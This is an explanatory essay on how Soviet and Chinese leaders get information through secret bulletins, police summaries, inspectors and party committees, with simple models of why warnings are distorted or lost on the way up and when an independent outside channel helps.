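# Internal Reporting and Inspection Channels for Leaders in the Soviet Union and China

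## How Soviet and Chinese leaders get information, and what outside scrutiny adds

Soviet leaders learned, and Chinese leaders still learn, what goes on beneath them through internal reporting and inspection channels such as secret bulletins, inspectors, security officers and party committees. All of these channels rely on people whom the leaders appoint, pay and can punish. Democracies have such channels too (most ministries have auditors), but a minister there can also read about his ministry's failures in a newspaper he does not control, which Soviet leaders mostly could not do and Chinese leaders mostly still cannot. Historians have large archives for studying how far the internal channels have made up for this lack. The question also matters today because a government that built advanced AI in secret would depend on much the same channels to find out that something had gone wrong.

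### The party-state

The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union until 1991, and the Chinese Communist Party has ruled mainland China since 1949. Both built what political scientists call a party-state. In this system, ministries, provinces, factories and universities have their own managers, but each also has a party committee. That committee answers to a higher one, and so on up to the Politburo, the small body that decides the main questions of policy. In a Chinese province, the party secretary outranks the governor.

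Party committees keep lists of the posts they fill or approve. The Soviet word for such a list, *nomenklatura*, came to mean the officials who held those posts. A factory director or county head therefore owes his job, and his next one, to the level above him, and the people below him cannot vote him out. His superiors very often judge him by figures he supplies himself.

The press is part of the same structure. *Soviet Public Opinion and the Effectiveness of Party Ideological Work* (1983) describes Soviet print, broadcasting and political lecturing as working under the immediate direction of the party committee in each territory, so a provincial paper answered to the people it would have had to expose. Chinese censorship is more selective. Talgatova's *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026) reviews research, begun by King, Pan and Roberts, which finds that China's censors concentrate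 on posts that could help people organise. Another study in her review finds them more tolerant of some complaints about performance than of challenges to the party's primacy. Some bad news therefore circulates, but a subject's status can change. Talgatova notes that public health is ordinarily non-political until a crisis politicises it.

Both states also built a political police. The Soviet one had many names before it became the KGB in 1954. In China, the Ministry of Public Security has shared the work with the Ministry of State Security since 1983. These bodies repress people and also report on them, which is the role this section covers.

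### The dictator's dilemma

The Roman emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing. The Greek cities that held musical contests took to sending him every prize, and he concluded that only the Greeks really knew how to listen. The economist Ronald Wintrobe tells this story from Suetonius in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on the political economy of dictatorship. His point is that a ruler whom people fear cannot tell admiration from prudence. The more power he has over his subjects, the less they dare tell him, and the less he knows about where he stands. (The phrase has a second, unrelated sense, which a note on Russian censorship in FREE Policy Briefs recalls: the difficulty of keeping an economy open while keeping democratic ideas out.)

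*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the modern example of Nicolae Ceaușescu. In December 1989, the Romanian leader addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest, and the crowd jeered, even though his own officials had assembled it. Video shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

They also put the dilemma into a small model. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler is popular, and let *q* be the chance that people cheer even though he is not; *q* rises with repression. A popular ruler always hears cheering. On hearing it, then, he should put the chance that he is popular at

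*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

In a hypothetical case where *p* is 40% and only one in ten unpopular rulers gets cheered, cheering raises the estimate to about 87%. If nine in ten get cheered, it raises the estimate to only about 43%, and the ruler learns almost nothing. He must then decide whether to call out the security forces without knowing whether he faces a threat.

Wintrobe concluded that repression leaves the ruler less secure. Gehlbach and colleagues doubt that this follows, because a repressive state can also mobilise its forces easily. In their model, the most repressive ruler mobilises every time and survives without knowing whether he needed to. This is a fair correction for revolts, but it is less reassuring about other dangers. A ruler can fill the streets with police against a plot he cannot see, but he has no such blanket precaution against a design fault that nobody has reported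 to him.

Wintrobe's dilemma concerns subjects, but fear also affects officials. Egorov and Sonin (2024) find it surprising that dictators, who need good information to stay in power, end up "almost as a rule" in an informational vacuum, surrounded by loyal and incompetent subordinates. Kaasik (2022), in *On the Attitudes of Residents of the Estonian SSR*, writes that the party in Soviet Estonia "lied to its own subjects as well as to itself" about public opinion.

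### Dimitrov's answer

Single-party communist states have on average outlasted every other kind of dictatorship, although the problems described so far suggest they should have been short-lived. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov starts from this puzzle in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), which argues that rulers can solve, or at least ease, the dilemma by building institutions that collect information and carry it to the top. Interviewed by Christopher Marquis for *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, he named three: the party, state security, and internal media, meaning classified journalism that only officials may read. He said that every autocracy has a secret police, but only communist regimes have had all three institutions.

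Other scholars had proposed that autocrats learn about discontent from elections, protests or a somewhat freer press. Dimitrov accepts that these produce information, but objects that they also inform the public. Citizens who see a large protest learn that others share their anger and may join them, whereas officials can learn of the same anger from a secret report without that risk. Dimitrov therefore expects communist leaders to prefer "vertical" channels, which carry information only upward, and he regards publicly visible channels mainly as theatre that shows the government responding to grievances.

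Letters of complaint fit this preference well, because each is a private matter between a citizen and an office. Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that people who write in about a problem such as an unpaid pension do not lie, because they want it solved, whereas people under surveillance often know they are being watched and perform. Officials came to treat the number of letters as a measure of trust. Dimitrov found that Bulgarian insiders worried when complaints fell, and he cites Xi Zhongxun, the father of Xi Jinping, as having the same view in China. Officials also knew that expressed support could be false. CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023) includes the recollection of a former employee of a Bulgarian polling centre, who used to report that 90 to 92% of people agreed with official policy. The pollsters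 told the leadership, which already knew, that this could not be true.

Dimitrov's evidence comes from about thirty archival collections and nearly a hundred interviews, and most of it concerns China and Bulgaria. He wanted to compare China with a communist state whose history he could follow from beginning to end. Bulgaria, like China, was a unitary state with no Soviet troops on its soil, a territorially concentrated minority, and repression that declined over time. The Soviet Union did not qualify because it was a federation. He finds that China and Bulgaria built similar systems in their first decade or so, then diverged as Bulgaria developed a welfare state that tried to anticipate demands while China went through the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. Both faced a crisis of mass discontent in 1989, and only the Chinese regime survived.

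Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, had good reports on popular unrest and knew that members of his own Politburo were plotting against him, but they still removed him in November 1989. Growth had slowed, so he had little to hand out, and people were no longer afraid enough for selective repression to work. Matovski (2024), in a review of *Dictatorship and Information*, adds that security service reports on the growing discontent emboldened the plotters.

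*The Case of the Soviet Union During the Brezhnev Era* (2014), a narrower study, supports the same conclusion. The KGB tracked dissent, opinion polls measured general satisfaction, and complaint letters showed what people wanted the state to give them. None was enough alone, but together they gave the leadership a surprisingly nuanced picture.

This is hard to reconcile with Kaasik's account of a party that lied to itself. Perhaps both are right, and accurate reports circulated inside an organisation that kept professing something else. Archives cannot settle the question for China today. Dimitrov told Marquis that the government knew before the protests of late 2022 how unpopular its zero-COVID policy was, but he acknowledged in his National Committee interview that no archival evidence on the episode exists yet.

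A larger limit is that nearly all of this evidence is about discontent. Dimitrov shows that communist leaders could learn how angry people were, but this does not mean they could learn that a reactor was unsafe, which was probably harder. A pensioner whose money has not come knows this first-hand and gains by saying so, while an engineer who finds a fault may share the blame for it or work for someone who does. Discontent also has thousands of witnesses, so officials can add up their letters and look for trends. According to the CACR interview, regimes gradually learned to set aside untypical, one-off rumours because they did not know what to do with them. That is sensible for tracking public opinion, but a warning about a new technical danger will usually look exactly like a one-off rumour. Dimitrov also says that an analyst needs a question to turn raw data into information, and analysts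 will not ask about a danger that has not occurred to them.

### Five steps of a warning

Suppose a relief valve sticks at an ammonia plant. For a reporting channel to prevent an explosion, five steps must all succeed. An engineer has to *notice* the problem and *write it down* in a log that her foreman signs. The plant, the ministry and the leader's own office each have to *pass it up*, and each can drop it or tone it down. The leader has to *believe* it, although the ministry's annual report on his desk praises the plant's safety record. He then has to *act* by shutting the plant in a season when he has promised fertiliser to the farms.

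The steps help sort the cases that open Dimitrov's book. In April 1999 some 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement gathered outside the leadership compound in Beijing. They had coordinated by email and on bulletin boards, and neither security ministry had noticed. When workers rose across East Germany in 1953, the leaders had not received enough warning, so the failure was somewhere in the first three steps. In 1959 Mao had reports of unrest in other Tibetan areas but did not believe it would spread to Lhasa. East Germany in the 1980s failed at action, as Bulgaria did. In 1983 the Stasi, the East German state security ministry, predicted very accurately which opposition groups would grow, but could not stop them. The whole sequence can work, as it did in 2005, when the Beijing police learned of a planned anti-Japanese march and prevented it by texting every mobile phone registered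 in the city to tell people to stay away.

### What outside scrutiny adds

Outside scrutiny is examination by people who can investigate and publish their findings without permission from those they examine or from those people's superiors, and whom those superiors cannot punish for doing so. This definition is a standard for comparison. Few newspapers, courts or universities fully meet it, even in democracies, and secrecy laws keep most of them out of weapons plants.

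The best-known argument for outside scrutiny concerns famine. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. China's leaders left the policies behind the famine of 1958–61 uncorrected for three years while nearly 30 million people died. Sen attributes this to the absence of opposition parties, free newspapers and contested elections. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1998) adds that the government misled itself by believing its own propaganda and the rosy reports of local officials.

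*Democracies and Famines* (2016) separates Sen's mechanism into three parts: newspapers alert citizens and the government, opposition politicians criticise, and voters can remove a government that does nothing. A free press can help with several of the five steps. A reporter who investigates uninvited may notice what officials overlook, and publication bypasses the people who might have withheld the warning. Readers can also give more weight to an author who had no reason to please the leader. Voters help with the step of acting by supplying a motive, whereas Zhivkov's reports, though excellent, did not help him at that step.

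All of this makes a remedy more likely but does not guarantee one. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, examines Sen's claim against the Bihar famine of 1966–67, in democratic India, and objects that the argument rests partly on a priori assumptions about human motivation. Sen also says that famine is the easiest case to analyse. A fault inside a closed institute is much harder for outsiders to see than hunger.

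None of Dimitrov's three channels meets the standard. A party committee reports to the committee that appointed its members. State security officers can enter a factory without the director's permission, but they may not publish their findings, and their careers depend on the same leadership. The Chinese journalists who write *neican* ("internal reference" reports, graded by the reader's rank) may investigate matters that the public press cannot cover, but they write only for officials, who can punish them.

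Several other channels come closer to the dangers that specialists notice first. Factories and provinces report statistics about themselves to their superiors. Soviet state control bodies audited ministries and enterprises, while China's discipline inspection commissions investigate party members, and temporary teams from the party centre inspect provinces, state firms and universities. Soviet research institutes had a secrecy office, the first department, which state security supervised. Many Chinese companies, including AI developers, have party committees. Officers stationed in Soviet defence factories as military representatives could reject faulty products. Scientific academies reviewed large projects. Some of these people could investigate without asking the manager's permission, but none could count on publishing a finding that the leadership wanted kept quiet.

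For people who report through internal channels, the risk of punishment by a superior depends on whom they examine. An inspector from Beijing has little to fear from the head of a county but a great deal to fear from the Politburo. An internal channel can therefore be quite independent of a factory and fairly independent of a province, but still dependent on the top leader. If the danger comes from a policy so closely tied to that leader that people take criticism of it for disloyalty, the journalist, the security officer and the inspector all have the same reason to keep quiet. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards that look separate fail for the same reason, and adding another of the same kind does little good.

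## Why warnings are distorted on the way up, and when a second channel helps

Fear is one reason subordinates tell a leader what he already thinks, but many would do it without fear. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that an ordinary bonus scheme can produce the same conformity, even under a boss who does not enjoy flattery.

### The yes-man model

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic case. A boss needs to estimate some quantity *X*, such as the highest safe pressure for a boiler. He has a rough estimate, *B*. An engineer can get a better one, *S*, and the harder she works, the better it will be. Neither of them will ever learn the true value of *X*, so the only way he can encourage her to work hard is to pay her more the closer her report is to his own estimate.

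This works well as long as she has no idea what *B* is. Her best guess at the boss's figure is then her own honest estimate, and more care brings the two closer. The trouble starts when she picks up a hint, *H*, of what he thinks, perhaps from a speech or from what happened to the last engineer. Her best report is now a mixture:

*r* = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wH*

The weight *w* depends on how well she can guess his opinion. If the errors in her estimate, his estimate and the hint are independent, with variances *s*, *b* and *h*, and she knows nothing else about *X*, then *w* = (*s* + *b*)/(*s* + *b* + *h*). When the hint is perfect, *h* is zero, so *w* is 1 and she repeats his opinion. As the hint gets noisier, *w* falls toward zero and her report approaches her honest estimate.

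Suppose a boss believes the figure is 100 bar, his subordinate's tests point to 60, and she weights the two equally. She reports 80. If he knows she does this, he can try to work back to her test result, but he does not know exactly what she has heard about his view. If she thought he believed 110, a report of 80 would mean a test result of 50, and if she thought he believed 90, it would mean 70. He is not misled on average, but he loses information, and he loses more the better she knows his view. In Prendergast's model, firms may therefore give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and the incentive to conform also tends to centralise decisions.

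A boss who does not allow for the shading is worse off. He treats the engineer's 80 as an independent second opinion, averages it with his own 100 and settles on 90, although the boiler tested at 60. He also becomes more confident in his estimate, and hearing from ten more engineers who had heard the same rumour would increase his confidence further.

This distortion depends on the truth staying hidden. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government, which lacks that feedback. He gave no measurements, but his argument fits a Soviet ministry rather well. Feedback about rare dangers, however, is scarce everywhere. An engineer who correctly warns of a 1% yearly chance of an explosion has about a 90% chance of seeing no explosion in ten years and looking like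 an alarmist.

Advisers may shade their advice even when their aims are nearly the same as the leader's. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and differs from her only in giving no weight to the benefits of choosing none of them. He leans towards the project that looks better on its face, because she might otherwise reject them all, and both can end up worse off. An academy that badly wants a reactor built, whatever the design, would have the same reason to favour the design that is easiest to sell.

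### Distortion that builds up over years

The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze extends the problem over time in a 2024 paper that shares Wintrobe's title, *The Dictator's Dilemma*. Let *v* be the gap between the country's real performance and the ruler's plan (negative for a shortfall), and let *e* be the part of the gap that his advisers hide. The ruler sees only *v* − *e*. In simplified form, the model is

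d*v* = −*α*(*v* − *e*)d*t* + *σ*d*W*

d*e* = −*k* *g*(*e*, *v*)d*t*

In the first line, the ruler corrects whatever gap he can see, at speed *α*, while random shocks (*σ*d*W*) such as bad weather push the country off course. In the second, the advisers hide more over time, at a rate set by *k*. The function *g* is never negative, because an adviser who reported honestly after a lie would have to explain why things had suddenly got worse.

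In Putkaradze's simulations, the gap shrinks by about a factor of ten in the first year, while the advisers are still fairly honest. It then grows to several times its original size after 150 months. The ruler notices little of this because *e* falls along with *v*, so the difference between them stays small. Making his control ten times stronger only roughly halves the growth.

This is a neat account of how a ruler can feel in command of a country that is falling apart, but much of it follows directly from the assumptions. When Putkaradze lets advisers quietly take back small lies, some simulated regimes stay stable for forty years. He also did not measure the rates, and derived *k* from the eight to ten years that democracies usually allow a leader, assuming that a government takes that long to deteriorate.

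Putkaradze fits his model to Soviet grain production in 1928–40, using the difference between official figures and low Western estimates. That gives at most thirteen yearly points, to which he fits several parameters, and many curves would pass near them. Published figures also don't show what Stalin's subordinates told him in private. Most importantly for the question of secret police and inspectors, the ruler in the model has no source except his advisers, so the model cannot show whether another source would have saved him.

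### Levels and channels

A warning usually passes through many officials before it reaches the leader. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) describes public bureaucracies as having many layers whose main function is to pass information to the next one. Suppose there are five levels between a workshop and the leader, and each passes a warning on with probability 0.8. (The numbers in this part are invented.) The warning reaches the leader with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so about two warnings in three are lost. Softening compounds in the same way, so if each level reduces the stated severity by a fifth, the version the leader reads conveys about a third of the original severity.

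Cutting two levels would raise a warning's chance of getting through to 0.51. But the levels are not independent, since each official passes on what he expects his superior to welcome. If everyone knows that the leader does not want to hear about a subject, all five probabilities may fall together. At 0.5 each, only 3% of warnings would get through.

The obvious remedy is to add channels that bypass the hierarchy, such as a secret policeman in the factory or an inspector from the capital. Let each of *k* channels (a different *k* from Putkaradze's) deliver a warning with probability *p*, independently of the others, except that with probability *c* the topic is closed to all of them. The chance that at least one delivers it is

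(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.5, this gives:

| Channels | No closed topics (*c* = 0) | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A second channel helps a lot when *c* is small. When *c* is 0.4, no number of channels can raise the chance above 0.60, because of the common-cause failure described earlier. A leader who already has three channels gains about 4 percentage points by adding a fourth, and about 9 by lowering *c* to 0.3. A newspaper outside his control might find only one danger in five, but if its chances do not depend on what he has closed, it would raise the chance from 0.53 to 0.62, above the limit for internal channels.

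Closed topics also make silence hard to interpret. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, and his channels never raise false alarms. If three channels with no closed topics report nothing, he can lower his estimate to about 1.4%. With *c* at 0.4, he can lower it only to 5%, and even if a hundred such channels reported nothing, it would stay above 4%. He may not realise this, because the same channels can work well on every subject people feel free to report.

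Putkaradze reaches a similar result when he gives his ruler ten advisers who grow dishonest at different rates. Their average still follows the real shortfall down, so a ruler who relies on it learns little from having ten. The advisers' opinions do diverge, however, and Putkaradze recommends listening to all of them without letting those opinions converge.

### When the inspector and the inspected come to terms

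An inspector can fail even if he does not fear the leader. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper for an article that appeared in 1986, Tirole studied what happens when a supervisor and the person he supervises form a coalition against the principal who employs them both. He argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and communication.

If a report of bad welds would cost a hypothetical factory director a bonus of 100 roubles, he would pay the inspector up to 100 to suppress it. The ministry can outbid him by offering the inspector more than 100 for every documented fault. The bribe could also be a flat or a job for a nephew. The inspector might also agree in advance not to look. For this case, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) recommend widening the gap between what he earns for an empty report and what he earns for one with evidence.

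How well such payments work depends on the kind of evidence. An inspector can hide an X-ray of a cracked weld but cannot easily forge one. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that collusion adds no cost for the principal when reports rest on such "hard" information. Early warnings about new technology are mostly "soft". An inspector's unease about a design, for example, is something he could invent to collect a reward. Tirole thought that a principal could make no use of reports that nobody can verify. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, were less pessimistic, because colluders also keep secrets from each other, which makes it harder for them to agree on a deal.

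Chinese rulers knew long before 1949 that warnings were distorted on the way up. Under the Qing dynasty, senior local officials could write to the emperor in confidential memorials. Miao, Noe and Yan (2024), in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, treat each decision to report a colleague as a calculation that weighs the risk of revenge against the gains from collusion. A ministry will outbid a corrupt director only if it wants the finding, and a minister who has promised the leader that the plant will open in May has no reason to pay for it.

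### What one prefecture kept from its province

Historians rarely see what officials chose not to report to their superiors, since the superiors' archives hold only what arrived. For *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) used emails that were leaked in December 2014 from the party's propaganda department in a prefecture (the level between province and county) in south-central China. The department's work included collecting citizens' complaints from the internet. It put some into reports for its provincial superiors and others into reports that stayed inside the prefecture. Comparing the two sets of reports shows which complaints it withheld from the province.

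From January to November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them to the province. Pan and Chen coded each complaint by hand, noting whether it accused officials of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or violence, and whether those officials worked for the prefecture or for a county below it. They also checked where members of the prefecture's leadership had been born or had worked.

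| Complaint accuses | Sent up | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture | 17 | 78 | 22% |
| A county with ties to prefecture leaders | 71 | 187 | 38% |
| A county without such ties | 68 | 136 | 50% |

(Pan and Chen's text gives 31% for the first row, which does not match their counts.) The department sent up 43% of all the complaints that did not accuse the prefecture. The gap barely changes when they control for the importance of the complaint, whether the writer had first-hand experience, and whether the province was responsible for the matter. The result for connected counties is weaker and is significant only at the 10% level in the full regression.

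The department could be quite blunt in choosing what to report. It told the province that people had accused a police chief in one county of torturing suspects, but not that city management officers in another county had reportedly beaten citizens outside a building where officials were holding a conference on petitions and social stability.

The department did not need to forge anything. It sent reports that were true but incomplete, and an omission is harder to punish than a false statistic. It could not hide most complaints from the public, since 84% were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Provincial officials could have found them with a search engine. The prefecture withheld them from its reports anyway, which suggests to Pan and Chen that nobody in the province was looking.

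The head of a prefecture's propaganda department and the prefecture's party leaders form the kind of coalition Tirole describes. He is supposed to report their failings, but he owes his promotion to them and not to the propaganda department above him. The local police and petition office also answer mainly to these leaders, so a province that added their reports to the department's would have three channels that could all fail for the same reason.

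Pan and Chen studied one prefecture, cannot completely rule out a forged archive, and do not know what officials said on the telephone. The prefecture does not look unusual, though, because leaders faced similar career incentives in 45 of the 54 others they sampled. Most of the complaints are about corruption and poor services, not hidden technical faults. Complaints about pollution or schools were more likely to be reported upward than accusations against the prefecture, so news of a hazard that embarrasses nobody may reach higher officials fairly often. But complaints that affected more than one household were 46 percentage points less likely to be reported upward than those that affected only one, although few complaints affected only one household.

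### Why some rulers tolerate a partly free press

A ruler might want journalists to check on his officials, but, as Dimitrov objected, the public reads the same news. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that how much media freedom a dictator allows depends partly on oil. A ruler with large oil revenues depends less on his officials' performance and has more to lose from a revolt, so he censors more. In their cross-country data, media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones.

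In Peter Lorentzen's 2014 model of Chinese censorship, the central government lets reporters investigate lower officials but adjusts how much bad news it allows to the level of social tension, so that grievances do not add up to a revolt. The government gets part of the benefit of a watchdog press without the full risk.

Local officials have their own preferences about what newspapers print. Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found that local Chinese papers underreported corruption scandals involving high officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in those scandals. Papers underreported more when the official was well connected, and less when they relied on advertising revenue.

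In the formula, a tolerated press lowers *c* for local officials' failings, at least where those officials have no power over the reporters. It does little to lower *c* for subjects that the centre itself has closed to the press. If Lorentzen is right, the centre will also close more subjects when tension rises, so *c* may be highest in an emergency, when the leader most needs a second channel.

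## Internal reference reports in China and closed bulletins in the Soviet Union

A ruler can avoid the risks of a tolerated press by having journalists write only for him and his officials. Reporters at Xinhua, China's official news agency, and at the larger party newspapers produce *neican* (internal reference reports) alongside their published stories. Soviet leaders also had closed bulletins, but they relied more on the secret police for bad news at home.

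### From the reporter to the leader's desk

The same Xinhua reporters write both public news and internal reports, according to Dimitrov's January 2025 essay *Eyes Only*. For example, if a reporter in a provincial capital learns that a county has hidden several deaths in a coal mine, she writes the story, and her editors decide whether to publish it or send it up as an internal report.

Stories often become neican (internal reference reports) because they cannot be published openly. Liebman (2005), in *Watchdog or Demagogue?*, a study of the Chinese media and the courts, cites an interviewee's estimate that *Focus*, an investigative programme on state television, turned 80% of its blocked reports into internal ones. In February 2026, Lingua Sinica's *Journalists and Spies* also described blocked investigations being turned into internal reports.

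The editors also give each report a grade, which determines who can read it. Xinhua has four main grades for domestic news, and more alarming reports go to fewer people.

| Xinhua bulletin | Main readers |
|---|---|
| Attachment to the Domestic Dynamics Proof | Politburo Standing Committee |
| Domestic Dynamics Proof | Leaders of provinces and ministries, and their deputies |
| Internal Reference (*Neibu Cankao*) | Heads of prefectures and departments |
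| Internal Reference Selection | County and regimental officials |

A reporter at a provincial newspaper would have less chance of reaching leaders in Beijing, because the paper's internal reports go mainly to the province's own leaders. The best chance is for Xinhua or the *People's Daily* to reprint a report. Liebman found that in 2000 they reprinted 54 internal reports from the *Hubei Daily*, and top national leaders issued instructions in response to five of them.

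A leader who receives the mine story can ignore it, read it, or write a *pishi* (an instruction) on it. The leader may use the pishi to order an investigation, approve a proposal, or merely tell officials to give the matter "emphasis". Tsai (2015), in *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model*, treats the report and the instruction together as a pattern of policy-making found only in China. Dimitrov, citing Tsai, explains that under the bureaucracy's internal rules a report with a pishi automatically becomes a policy document, so a journalist's report can bind a ministry.

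The instruction then goes down to whoever is responsible for the mine, which may well be the province that failed to supervise it. Follow-up seems to be weak. One of Liebman's interviewees told him officials solved nearly all the problems *Focus* raised on air but never addressed most of those in its internal reports. Leaders get too many reports to answer them all, and officials can ignore a secret memorandum but would not dare ignore something millions of people have just watched. Other journalists disagreed and thought internal reports were still the best way to get a decision, since a leader who takes an interest often gets results at once.

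Writers can benefit personally when a leader writes a pishi on their report. Some universities and think tanks count a pishi from a provincial leader or higher as equal to an article in a core journal, according to China Media Project's *written comment*. Academics have told Dimitrov that internal reports can bring bigger bonuses and faster promotion than published papers. This resembles the bonus scheme in Prendergast's model of yes-men, in that the leader's reaction determines the reward.

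### The rules of 1953

Xinhua produced its main bulletin, *Neibu Cankao*, without fixed guidelines until July 1953, when the Central Committee issued a set of regulations. Schoenhals (1985), in *Elite Information in China*, reconstructed the system from these and other party documents without, it seems, ever seeing an issue. He put the readership at perhaps one or two thousand and called the bulletin the most exclusive of its kind. The regulations, which he found still in force in the 1980s, gave reporters six topics:

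1. how localities carry out the party's policies, and especially their difficulties, errors and shortcomings;
2. the political mood of different social groups, their hardships, and their opinion of the authorities;
3. problems in "united front" work, meaning the party's dealings with groups outside it;
4. party experiments too new for open reporting;
5. details of natural disasters, and the activities of counter-revolutionaries;
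6. other important matters unsuitable for the public press.

The first topic covers how well officials carry out a policy. No topic on the list covers whether the policy is a mistake, though a reporter could address this indirectly by recording what people said about it.

She also had to keep her own views out. Under the regulations, journalists were responsible only for objective facts and could neither comment on them nor ask the authorities to do anything. An item from Ningxia in the late 1970s gives the flavour. It described crowds burning incense and asking the gods for medicine, and counted 28 trucks that brought people to one county on an October night. The editors did add, further down, that the area lacked doctors. (The *People's Daily* had a looser bulletin in which journalists could give opinions. One argued there in 1979 that people became confused when they knew too little about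 their leaders, not too much.)

The ban on opinions makes sense for a bulletin that rival politicians might try to use for lobbying, and it probably also kept out much flattery. It works much less well for reporting technical dangers. A reporter could write that a valve stuck twice in March, but the warning that the design will eventually fail is a judgement, so she could not give it herself. She could presumably quote an engineer who held that view, if she found one willing to be quoted.

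The regulations also determined who saw a report before it reached Beijing. Material on party committees below the prefecture level went straight to Xinhua's head office. A reporter writing about a provincial or municipal committee first had to show the text to a responsible person on that committee. If the committee disagreed, its comments went to Beijing with the report. She could still send the report, which was a real protection, but the people she was exposing learned what she knew, and she had to keep living and working in their province.

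The bulletin also helped the centre to control the rest of the party, which Schoenhals thought was in some ways almost more important than its use as a source of news. Dimitrov later coded all 3,612 issues from September 1949 to December 1964 and found plenty of bad news, including famine, shortages, theft by officials and unrest among minorities. Hostile remarks about the party and its policies were the most frequent subject. In public, meanwhile, the *People's Daily* concentrated on achievements.

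Mao said he read Xinhua's internal reference bulletin every day, and his reactions to it show how a leader can make a good source less useful. In 1953 he praised its coverage of abuses by rural officials. In 1959 he told provincial secretaries that its reports of unrest at Beijing University two years earlier had been exaggerated and had frightened him, and he suggested that this had helped bring on the Anti-Rightist Campaign, a purge of critics. He may have been right, but he also had an obvious interest in blaming his informants. In 1962 he attacked Xinhua for printing too many favourable reports on "responsibility systems", which gave farmers more say over their own plots, and forbade any more. Mao opposed the policy, and Schoenhals thinks he feared that the reports would win over his colleagues. His successors adopted it across the country after 1978.

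### Soviet bulletins, letters and police summaries

TASS, the Soviet news agency, also wrote for two audiences. Its restricted bulletins carried foreign reports and commentary that Soviet newspapers left out. Officials knew them by colour, and "white TASS" had more readers than the more secret "red TASS". Officials could use the bulletins to learn what the world thought of the Soviet Union, but they contained much less about conditions inside the country, such as those in its factories.

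Soviet leaders also got information from letters and the police. *Krestyanskaya Gazeta*, a newspaper for peasants founded in 1923, received enormous numbers of letters, printed few of them, and compiled digests of the rest for the party leadership. *Pravda* and other papers did the same, and by the end of the 1970s the Central Committee had a department for letters. A single unusual letter, such as one about a cracked boiler, could easily be lost in a digest, or it could be sent for comment to the factory that owned the boiler. Soviet rules forbade offices from forwarding a complaint to the official it accused, but offices kept doing it.

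The Soviet secret police began compiling regular summaries of the public mood, called *svodki*, in the early 1920s. Local officers wrote down what informers heard in barracks, villages and factory canteens. Their superiors condensed these notes, and headquarters sent monthly surveys to Stalin and a few other leaders. The surveys could be very frank. In 1930 the OGPU, as the secret police were then called, counted 13,754 mass disturbances in the countryside, a figure the historian Lynne Viola later took from their files. Most concerned collectivisation, the forced merging of peasant farms, which was Stalin's own policy. That March he retreated, blaming overzealous local officials in an article. Millions of peasants left the collective farms, but the drive resumed within a year. Police reports of revolt could make Stalin slow the policy, but apparently did not persuade him to abandon it.

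It is harder to say how accurate the summaries were. Sarah Davies, who studied the Leningrad files for the later 1930s, described party reports that began by assuring the reader of general approval before turning to complaints, while police reports dwelt on hostile remarks. An officer could look lazy if he found no enemies and negligent if he found too many. The historian Peter Holquist has argued that Soviet surveillance was meant to reshape the population as well as observe it, which gave officers little reason to sample opinion fairly.

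After 1954 the KGB continued to write such reports. It informed the Central Committee about strikes, leaflets, dissident writers and construction faults at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, and its chairman reported to the party leader each year on the agency's work.

The Chinese arrangement has a clear advantage over the Soviet one because miners know that the Xinhua reporters interviewing them cannot arrest them. A reporter is also free to attribute a problem to a shortage of doctors, whereas a policeman's training and promotion both push him to look for a culprit. China's leaders receive reports from their own political police as well. Soviet state security had better access than journalists, with officers and informers inside closed plants and institutes that no journalist could enter. A leader might reasonably prefer the police for information about a secret laboratory, but a reporter would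 be more useful for finding out about a mine accident that a province had hidden.

### What kind of success

*Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, an extract from the political scientist Wang Shaoguang's 2014 book, recounts the best-known success stories of China's internal reference reports. The most famous began on 3 March 1986, when four senior scientists, whose earlier work included China's first atomic bomb and first satellite, wrote to the Central Committee urging it to keep up with strategic technologies abroad. Deng Xiaoping wrote on their letter that the matter needed a quick decision. Over the next six months more than 200 experts drew up a plan, and after three rounds of assessment the leadership approved the National High-Tech R&D Program, known as the 863 Program after the year and month of the letter.

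In another letter, in February 1984, 32 scientists asked for a research base in Antarctica, and China opened one a year later for less than the 110 million yuan they had requested. Young economists at a conference in 1984 devised a plan to let market prices develop alongside planned ones, and the government adopted it within months. In 1987 a researcher at the state planning commission sent a report through Xinhua on opening the coast to foreign trade, and Deng backed the idea the following January. Cao Siyuan, a researcher at a government centre, got his draft bankruptcy law to the State Council through a delegate to the national legislature. When 41 of 50 speakers opposed it at its first review, he telephoned every member of the legislature's standing committee, and it passed in December 1986 with no votes against.

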